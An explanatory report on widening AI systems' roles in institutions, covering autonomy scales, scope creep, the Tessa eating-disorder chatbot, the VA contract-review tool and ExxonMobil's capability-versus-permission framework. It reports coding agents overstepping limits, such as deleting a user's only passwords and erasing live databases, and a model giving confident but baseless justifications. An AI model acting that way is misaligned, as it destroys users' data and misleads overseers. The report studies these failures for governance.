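# Deciding which further tasks an AI system should take on in an institution

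## What it means to widen an AI system's role

Hospitals, councils, banks and charities usually bring in an AI system for one job, such as answering common questions or transcribing meetings. If it does that job acceptably, people soon suggest others, and someone has to judge whether the evidence that justified using it for the first job also supports using it for the next. Older software raised this question less often because a payroll program, for example, cannot draft a tenancy agreement. Many current AI systems run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and will respond fluently to almost any written request. A model installed to summarise reports can also draft a tenancy agreement, and the draft will look competent even if nobody has checked whether the model does such work well.

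### Tasks, roles and autonomy

A task is a unit of work with a defined input, a defined output and a standard of success. For example, "answer a tenant's question about rent arrears correctly from the published policy" is a task, but "help with housing" is too vague to be one. A system's role is the set of tasks that an institution has authorised it to do, with the conditions attached to them. The deployer is the institution that uses the system, and the provider is the company that builds or sells it. Oversight is the work people do to check and monitor the system's work and, if necessary, stop it.

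An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund. Its autonomy level is how far it may act on a task without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work while the agent helps on request. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and the work. At the third, the agent leads and the user is a consultant whom it asks for preferences and expertise. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when a specified risk requires approval. At the highest, the user is an observer who only monitors. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales, which predate AI agents, to a ten-level scale that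 Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. An institution needs to decide separately what a system does and how closely people watch it, but other scales combine the two. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale on which a system rises from "restricted" to "partial" autonomy by handling a range of tasks instead of a single one.

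Scope creep is the growth of a system's role without a decision to widen it. The phrase comes from project management, where TechTarget's *scope creep* defines it as the gradual addition of features or deliverables beyond a project's original parameters. Scholars of technology law use a related term, function creep, which *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On this definition, a change in kind looks like more of the same, and people who don't notice it have no chance to contest it. Scope creep is not always harmful, and a role widened by decision is not scope creep even if the decision is a poor one.

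### Three kinds of widening

An assessment of an AI system covers specific work, done for specific people under specific supervision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accordingly puts the system's intended application, operating conditions and boundaries at the start of risk management. If any of these changes, the assessment may no longer apply to the system the institution is running.

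The most visible way to widen a system's role is to give it a new type of task. FINOS's *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, guidance from a financial-industry software foundation, gives the example of a firm that introduces a language model for client communications and later uses it to generate investment advice. Checking that letters are clear does not test whether an investment suits the client. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on digital experiments, makes the point in statistical terms. If a trial contained many simple questions and only a few complaints, analysts can, under suitable assumptions, reweight the results to match a workload with more complaints. But if it contained no complaints, more data on simple questions will not let them estimate how the system performs on complaints.

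An institution can also widen a system's role by supervising it less on the same task. If a person reads every letter the system drafts before it goes out, the quality of the letters sent depends on both the system and the reader. Suppose the system gets five letters in a hundred wrong and the reader catches four of them. The office sees one bad letter in a hundred go out and may conclude that it hardly needs the reader, but without the reader it would send out five.

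Experiments on coding agents, which write and run software, suggest that such differences can be large. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four agent products harmless requests and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the scope of the request. The rate was 5.4 to 27.7 per cent in three products with permissive settings, and 0.2 to 4.5 per cent in the fourth, which asks before continuing. The rate for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the product. The products differ in other respects too, so the pause for approval may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a model's good result under one arrangement is weak evidence of how it will behave under another.

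The third kind keeps the task and the supervision the same but brings in new people, data or tools. A question-answering service for adults may serve children badly. Once a note-taking system can save its notes in the official record, its mistakes enter a record that others act on. Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026) argue in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* that errors stay contained when a system's reach is narrow and spread "exponentially" as it grows, though they support this with interviews and examples rather than measurements. People can also change without any decision by the institution. *From More to Better* notes that some users become better at prompting a system for certain tasks.

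Not every widening is dangerous. Extending a policy assistant to a neighbouring district may need little new testing once someone has confirmed that the policies are the same and the tenants are similar.

### Four routes by which roles grow

The orderly way to widen an AI system's role is through a formal request. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank whose committee recorded the risk tier of each approved use of AI, the controls for that tier, and who could approve changes and under what conditions. The bank then built these requirements into its lending systems, so that staff could not skip a validation step and exceptions needed sign-off from both the business and risk sides. A procedure like this covers only changes that people propose, and a system's role often widens without a proposal.

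Staff use a system for whatever it seems able to do. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of AI transcription in social work, for which it interviewed 39 social workers and managers. According to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, providers design and market these tools for administrative work such as note-taking. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that social workers also use them to draft statutory assessments and care plans. The law firm Browne Jacobson commented that AI might then be helping to form the detail of decisions, when the tools were there to transcribe the evidence. Interviews on this scale show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Most councils' own evaluations would not show that either,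 because they focused on measures such as time saved.

Supervision can loosen in the same informal way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how people use its coding agent. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without approving individual actions about 20 per cent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced approving each action with stepping in when needed, but the figures do not show whether this catches as many problems.

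A vendor update can add functions to an AI system without the deployer doing anything. This is easy to miss because the product keeps its name and its place on the website. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) warns that with AI systems "there is no 'final version' to validate against", and lists model updates, changed data and shifts in the context of use among the sources of new risk.

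Finally, an AI system's role can widen when an agent acts beyond its instructions. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder containing some junk, some project files and the only copy of a set of passwords still in use. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest, but several agents deleted the passwords as well. They had the ability and the access to do so, but not the user's authorisation. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the user permitted, the rate of such overreach in one product, Claude Code, rose from zero to 17.1 per cent on matched scenarios. They treat this mainly as a warning to test designers. It also gives deployers a reason to write down the limits, which the researchers observe that users rarely do.

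A second project, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs. Its designers wrote the scenarios to provoke overreach, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary office work. But Qu and colleagues cite real cases in which a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

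### Tessa, 2018 to 2023

Several of these changes occurred in one system, the chatbot Tessa. It began in 2018 as a research project funded in part by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Psychologists wrote the content, and X2AI, later called Cass, supplied the platform. The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder and consisted of an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments.

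The chatbot Tessa chose its replies from prewritten text, but some were still unsuitable. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and received a reply urging her to "keep on recognizing your great qualities". The researchers read transcripts at least monthly, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, and rewrote unsuitable replies. In the 26,305 lines of user comments received after 10 March 2020, when many corrections were in place, they found only a few minor errors. Because the replies were scripted, the researchers could remove a bad sentence once they found it.

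The researchers then tested the programme in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). Concern about weight and shape fell more among women who used the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. The difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation at both three and six months. The chatbot group also had about twice the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder. The trial found no difference in depression, anxiety or how far women had absorbed the ideal of thinness. It supported a scripted prevention programme for women at risk, but it did not compare Tessa with a human helpline. Chan and colleagues' screening had also excluded people who already appeared to have an eating disorder, referring them to NEDA's treatment directory and helpline.

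WIRED reported that NEDA offered Tessa free to the public from February 2022. During that year, Cass carried out what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". He told reporters for WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose new answers. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa had urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, and Cass removed the wording. Rauws maintained that it came from the script and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the original team, denied that her team wrote it.

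In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) told its helpline volunteers that it would close the line and "begin to pivot" to AI-assisted technology, naming the chatbot Tessa. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. NEDA later said that people had conflated two separate decisions and that it had never meant Tessa to provide the same human connection. People who heard about the closure still turned to the chatbot, including Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood. Tessa gave her a weight-loss target of one to two pounds a week and a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA withdrew the chatbot on 30 May 2023, less than a day after she supplied screenshots.

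The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reported Cass's finding that about 25 of the 25,000 messages exchanged over that holiday weekend were harmful. Because a single conversation contains many messages, this rate of one in a thousand does not show how many users received bad advice. NEDA also told the newspaper that it had received no complaints from 5,200 earlier users, which is hard to reconcile with the screenshots from October 2022.

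By then all three kinds of change had occurred. Tessa composed answers to open questions, a task the trial had not covered. Its users included people with eating disorders, whom the researchers had screened out of the trial. Fitzsimmons-Craft, whose team had once read the transcripts every month, no longer took part in its development. Accounts differ on who knew about the upgrade. Rauws said it was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have agreed to it. The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue* reports her statement that NEDA believed the original version was still running. Both accounts could be right, since a contract can permit an upgrade that nobody at the client notices.

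Sharp, Torous and West (2023) conclude in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that nobody can assume results for a rule-based chatbot will hold for an AI one, or that results for an AI chatbot will still hold after a software upgrade. They point out that the original Tessa chatbot used an algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages, so it was never purely rule-based. A deployer that relied on the label "scripted" therefore had an imprecise idea of its product from the start.

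### A housing office's assistant

An invented case will make the later questions concrete. A council's housing office runs an assistant that answers tenants' questions from the council's published policy. It replies to tenants directly and cannot open their files. Before launch, staff tested it on past questions whose answers they knew. After a good first year, managers propose four further tasks: drafting replies to complaints about repairs, sorting repair requests by urgency, approving refunds under 50 pounds, and ranking applicants for housing. They justify all four on the grounds that tenants have been getting good answers, but they have not specified who would check the work or how often. Complaints contain personal details, a repair request may describe a gas leak, a refund moves public money, and a place in the ranking can determine whether a family gets a home.

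## What success at one task shows about another

The housing managers argue for the four new tasks on the grounds that tenants have been getting good answers. To justify adding complaints, repairs, refunds and rankings, they need to show that the system does its present task well, that each new task needs the same abilities, that the system will do it under the same conditions, and that its mistakes will be no harder to notice. If all of this is true, the system will do the new task well, or the office will soon find out that it doesn't. Employers routinely reason this way about staff, and it often works because certain human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can explain the arrears policy can usually also write a civil letter about a leaking roof. Abilities are grouped differently in AI systems, so each step of the argument needs checking.

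### Where the argument can fail

The claim that the system does its present task well may itself be poorly supported. A tenant who is wrongly told that she cannot appeal may never learn of the mistake, so few complaints in a year do not establish that the system made few errors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes how test scores can also overstate a model's ability: the model may have met similar questions in training, or the format may make it possible to guess the answers. The paper adds that an average score is little help in predicting any single case. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a well-known American mathematics contest, but that figure does not show whether it will solve a particular question, even one known to be easy.

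Two tasks can also carry the same label and need different abilities. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, one model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another, because the second demands much more. The number of steps in a task also affects success. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every sum is right. A system that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will complete the whole exercise correctly only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of ten), even though each sum is as easy as it would be alone. Ranking applicants for housing is similar, since one misread fact about income or family size can put an applicant in the wrong place.

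A change in the software around a model can greatly alter its results. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports on OpenAI's model playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. In an office, the difference might be a limit on document length or a missing file. The housing assistant can read the full text it uses to answer policy questions, but it cannot open the repair history it needs to reply well to a repairs complaint.

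The last step is to ask whether anyone will notice the assistant's mistakes. Staff can check an answer about arrears against the published policy in a minute. But if the assistant marks a dangerous repair as routine, the request waits in the queue with the other routine ones, and staff may not notice the error. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions. A client who judged it by eye would accept it. Reviewers miss errors even when they check everything, as the later section on oversight explains, and errors of this kind are harder to spot.

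### The consultants' experiment and what came after

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured the effects of AI's uneven ability in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which they circulated in 2023 and later published in *Organization Science*. The frontier is the boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks on which it makes their work worse. They call it jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

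The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to instructing it. About half of them (385) worked through 18 tasks related to developing a new product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster than those without it, and graders rated their work more highly.

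The other 373 consultants worked on a business problem using figures and interviews with customers and company staff. Without AI, 84 per cent found the correct answer, compared with 71 per cent with GPT-4 alone and 60 per cent with GPT-4 and the guide. Each group had about 120 members, so chance might explain the difference between the two groups that used AI, but it is unlikely to explain how much worse both did than the group without it. The AI users' answers still scored higher for coherence, averaging 6.90 with GPT-4 alone and 7.33 with the guide, against 5.86 without AI, so a manager who judged the work on coherence would have preferred the groups that were wrong more often.

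The researchers chose the business problem because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it. Ethan Mollick, one of the team, wrote on his blog One Useful Thing that such a task was hard to find, and that they settled on one where the model would give a wrong but convincing answer. The result therefore shows that a consultant's ordinary duties include such tasks, but not how common they are. Because the study measured people working with AI, the loss may partly reflect misplaced trust in the model as well as the model's own weakness.

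GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the experiment does not show which consulting tasks are beyond AI today. GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, gives one measure of the change by comparing models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then about 15 months old, equalled or beat the professionals in 13.7 per cent of tasks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The news site CoinGeek reported 38.8 per cent for GPT-5 and 47 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led the version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with a rating of 1890. That rating compares models with one another, so it is not a success rate against professionals.

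AI systems did much worse on a different test of paid work at almost the same time. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the professional work in them at over 6,000 hours, an average of more than 25 hours a project. Human evaluators compare each AI system's finished work with a paid professional's. The main result is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects where evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

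When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of its projects. The best result on GDPval that autumn was nearly half of the tasks, though both tests use real professional work. The tests differ in length, subject and standard, and a manager who reads that AI "now matches professionals" loses sight of those differences.

That low figure has since risen, with the top score reaching 16.1 per cent in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). The Decoder attributes that score to Anthropic's Fable 5, and puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 per cent. The top score rose sixfold in nine months, so a system's failure at a task last year is also weak evidence about its successor. Even if scores were high, the tests would still differ from an actual job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect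 progress on such tests to go with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the materials, which is a good part of the work in many offices.

### How far success does carry over

Success at one task is some evidence that a system will succeed at another. GPT-4 helped the consultants across all 18 product-development tasks, which ranged from creative work to analysis, and the researchers struggled to find a task where it did harm. Microsoft reports that newer models generally outperform older ones, though not on every ability. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked above GPT-5.5 on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. An office that knows nothing else about two systems should expect the one that does better on policy questions to do better on complaints too.

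Choosing the better of two systems is easier than deciding whether it is good enough. Zhou and colleagues accept that average scores help somewhat in choosing between systems. But an average can't predict which particular pieces of work a system will get right, because it gives the same forecast for every piece.

Their alternative is to describe what each piece of work demands. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, each on a scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and understanding what other people think. Five cover branches of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

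A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared samples of its ratings with human ones. They also ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning should fail about half the questions at level 4. An institution that needs 19 right answers in 20 has to choose tasks well below that level.

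With both sets of scores, the researchers can compare a model's abilities with a task's demands. In their example, a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough of the third ability but too little of the second, so they would predict failure and could say what caused it. For their actual forecasts, they trained a statistical program on the demand ratings, each model's past results, and a rating of how easily someone could guess the answer.

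The forecasts' score is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Coin-tossing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. The average below gives more weight to the more accurate models.

| Model whose success the researchers forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
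| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

These are good results for tasks that were new to the forecasting program. A second program, which used a numerical summary of the words in each question, scored 0.81 on familiar tasks but only 0.48 on new benchmarks, which is no better than chance. Shared vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to whether a system will succeed. Policy questions and complaints both mention rent, repairs and landlords, and that may be the main reason the second task looks like a small step from the first.

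Microsoft says the method is about 88 per cent accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions in the 2025 study correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right 71 per cent of the time on those questions. The method does better than this, but the improvement is smaller than it looks from the 88 per cent figure alone.

The method is also weakest where institutions now most need it. Its forecasts for new benchmarks were less accurate for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of their questions and a shortage of very hard ones. They had few tests in which a system must act, see what happens and adapt, so the method is of little use for predicting how AI agents will perform. The scales also don't cover a system's tendencies,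 such as whether it keeps to its instructions. The questions demanded little verbal expression, and only about 300 tested the understanding of other people, though replying to an angry tenant requires both.

A housing office cannot run a test of 16,000 questions, but it can use the same idea by listing what each new task demands that the old one did not. A complaint reply needs tact and an accurate account of what happened at the property. To sort repairs, the system has to recognise danger in a vague description, such as a funny smell near the boiler. To issue a refund, it has to apply a rule to figures and then move money. To rank families fairly, it has to weigh many facts in the same way for hundreds of them. A year of answering policy questions tested very little of this. Each difference is something for the office to test before it relies on the system, and a later section works out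 how many trial cases that takes.

### Asking the system itself

A manager could describe a new task to an AI system and ask whether it can do it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how reliable such answers are. A model is well calibrated if, when it gives a 70 per cent chance of success, it succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. A model can have either quality without the other. For example, a model that gives 95 per cent for every task it will get right and 85 per cent for every task it will get wrong discriminates perfectly, but a manager who took the 85 per cent at face value would expect most of those tasks to succeed when all of them would fail.

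In the first experiment, models estimated their probability of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before any attempt, and separately did the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although successive Claude models did improve.

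The second experiment made failure costly. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, and the model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers told the model the outcome of each contract it accepted and kept the record of outcomes in view.

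Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its earnings rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 went on accepting almost as many as before and earned roughly nothing. After a run of contracts in which it had failed half the time, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50 per cent. The models' decisions were approximately rational given these estimates, so the bad results came from the estimates.

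The researchers then gave models a longer task, with up to 70 steps to fix a fault in a real software project, and asked them after each step how likely they were to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

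These results cover only programming. In the first two experiments, the researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning to get a forecast before the attempt. The study had no human comparison group, and people are often poor judges of their own abilities. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

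There is some evidence on the other side. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. All the models they tested, once large enough, had some grasp of how much they knew. The two findings are compatible, because knowing the extent of one's information on a topic is narrower than forecasting success at a piece of work.

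The assistant's general claim that it can sort repair requests gives the housing office almost no evidence that it can. Its confidence ratings for individual cases might still help staff decide which ones a person should look at first, provided they have compared those ratings with real outcomes. Staff should not assume that nine in ten of the cases rated at 90 per cent will be right.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

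In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, used a language model to help review its contracts, a task far beyond what the model's fluency could justify. A presidential order in February had given agencies 30 days to complete such reviews. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) with no background in health care or government, started work on the VA's contracts on 17 March and had a first version of an AI tool by the next day. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained his code and the list of contracts that the tool flagged, and asked half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement to examine them.

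In the tool's first pass, the model extracted basic facts from each contract, such as its number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract.

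People expect a language model to be good at extracting a figure from a document, but even this went wrong. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. It sometimes had an outdated version of the contract and sometimes picked up an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were available in a public database. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

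In the second pass, the model had to do much more. It had to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, flag services that VA staff could easily perform themselves, and consider whether prices were reasonable. A person making these judgments would need to know how a hospital runs, which staff are available, what federal law requires and what similar contracts cost. Little of that appears in the opening pages of a contract, and Lavingia's instructions did not supply it. They also left terms such as "core medical" services undefined. ProPublica found that when he and his colleagues added clarifications after earlier runs, they did so only where the model had flagged too few contracts.

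The model flagged internet service for VA offices, on the grounds that it was several layers removed from clinical care and that staff could probably provide it. It also flagged a core part of the VA's own procurement system. Another contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The first pass had returned "not found" for every field, so the model had almost no information about this contract. It still classified the contract as meeting the criteria, citing the lack of evidence of essential medical procedures and "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

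That sentence about the ceiling lifts shows how fluent output hid the mismatch. Waldo Jaquith, a former Treasury contracting official, told ProPublica that "AI gives convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong." An older program with no data would probably have returned an error or a blank, and someone would have asked why. The language model returned a paragraph in the same form as its other verdicts, with a criterion, an application and a conclusion. Nearly every justification included some version of "direct patient care". Someone reading the list would have found it consistent and relevant to the instructions, and would have had to open the contract to discover that the reasoning had no basis.

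The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 VA cancellations, ProPublica reported, but nobody has shown how many of these started with the tool's flags. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before any termination and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. The VA said that its own experts and senior staff reviewed the contracts multiple times, and it called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". If those reviews were thorough, they may have caught most of the errors. Staff told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they couldn't tell who had made the final decisions.

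The VA was meanwhile considering further uses of AI. In March 2025 a senior official wrote to DOGE about disability claims, which took 130 days on average to decide. A small pilot had cut the time to under 30 days for 3 per cent of recent claims. The official wanted to raise that share to 30 per cent and then higher, until only the most complex claims took more than a few days. The 3 per cent figure measures only speed, and a claim can be decided quickly but wrongly. If the pilot had started with the simplest claims, as pilots often do, its results would be weak evidence of how well AI would handle the harder ones that came next.

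## Why being able to do a task is not permission to do it

A more accurate model would have flagged fewer Veterans Affairs contracts by mistake, but staff would have been just as unsure who made the final decisions to cancel contracts. Even when tests show that a system does a task well, someone has to decide whether it may do the task, under what conditions, and who will deal with its mistakes.

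### Capability, authorisation and technical permission

Capability is what a system can do to a measured standard under stated conditions. "It puts 98 of every 100 dangerous repairs in the urgent queue when tenants write in English" would describe a capability if someone had measured it, but "It can sort repair requests" is too vague. Authorisation is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, that a system may do a task under stated conditions. Technical permission is the access a system has to data, tools and accounts.

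The housing office's assistant could have any one of these without the others. It has only the capability if tests show that it drafts good replies to complaints when staff paste in the facts, but nobody has decided to use it for complaints and it cannot open the complaints inbox. It has only the authorisation if the head of housing approves it for sorting repairs from next month before anyone has tested it or connected it to the repairs queue. This is probably a bad decision, but other people can question it and the head of housing can withdraw it. The assistant has only the access if a contractor gives it a login to the payments system for a trial and forgets to remove it. With that login, it could already move public money, even though it cannot apply the refund rules reliably and nobody has decided that it may issue refunds.

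Missing authorisation is hardest to notice when a system has both the capability and the access to do a task, because the work goes ahead and looks fine. The coding agents that deleted the only copy of a set of passwords had both, but no authorisation. Software terms add to the confusion, since administrators "grant permissions" when they set up an account. Those settings determine what the system can reach, and the administrator may have chosen them for convenience. A later section explains how to limit access.

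It also matters who makes the decision. A team leader cannot authorise the assistant to rank applicants if the council reserves that decision for a committee. In some cases, covered in the next section, the law prevents even the committee from handing the decision over.

Authorising a task does not settle how closely people will supervise it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority (the decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). A council that authorises the assistant to handle refunds under 50 pounds could have a clerk confirm each payment, or it could let the assistant pay and have the clerk read a weekly list of payments. The task and the limit are the same, but the clerk can stop a wrong payment only under the first arrangement.

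### How ExxonMobil sets autonomy levels

Some companies have turned this distinction into a procedure. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the one they designed for ExxonMobil, the oil company where all six work. Reviewers there rate an AI system's capability on a scale from C1 to C5 and its allowed autonomy on a scale from A1 to A5.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the company lets it do (A) | What people do at that level of A |
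|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result when called | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it | Do the work, using the system as a tool |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice | Decide, and take every action themselves |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that people define | Carry out work in several steps under supervision | Supervise, and approve or reverse actions |
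| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make and carry out decisions within set policies | Write the policies beforehand |

The capability rating sets a ceiling, so the company can run a C3 system only at A3 or below. Reviewers choose the level by considering how much harm the system could do, whether people could undo its actions, who would be accountable, and what could limit the damage. If the risk is unacceptable at one level, they consider a lower one. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company does not deploy the system in its current form. Zheng and colleagues compare this with employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need approval first. They expect most systems to run between A1 and A3.

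Reversibility largely separates A3 from A4. At A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some other means of limiting the damage. A coding agent can meet this condition by saving its changes to a system that keeps every earlier version, but an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant cannot, because nobody can undo the reactions it sets off.

The paper describes two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed, one of which finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent calls other agents to locate the gap, work out its cause from the logs, and start a job to fill in the missing data. Each agent would rate C3 alone, but together they plan and complete the work from a goal, so the reviewers rated the whole system C4. An institution that assessed only the individual agents would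 have underestimated what the system could do and set the ceiling too low.

ExxonMobil runs this data-repair system at A3. An unsupervised repair could corrupt dependent data, introduce unnoticed errors, or waste computing power, so a person monitors the results, approves the most important actions, and can step in or reverse them. The company did not go as low as A2 because staff can check the repaired data against an independent record, each agent reasons in only three or four steps, and people can undo the repairs. Zheng and colleagues say that A2 would also have been workable, and that the company can move between the two levels as its confidence changes. This flexibility is limited because people can reverse a repair only if they notice that it went wrong. Zheng and colleagues don't discuss this limit, though their paper lists unnoticed errors among the dangers.

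The other system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who must review about 20,000 job logs, inspection records and other reports a year. It searches databases and procedures, reads engineering drawings, and calculates what size of equipment a well needs. The reviewers rated it C3 because it sends each question to one specialist agent and does not plan open-ended work. ExxonMobil runs it at A2, so engineers make every consequential decision and take every consequential action themselves. Staff have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and engineers often need unwritten knowledge to interpret the reports. The company cannot undo a sizing decision after a crew has installed the wrong equipment down a well.

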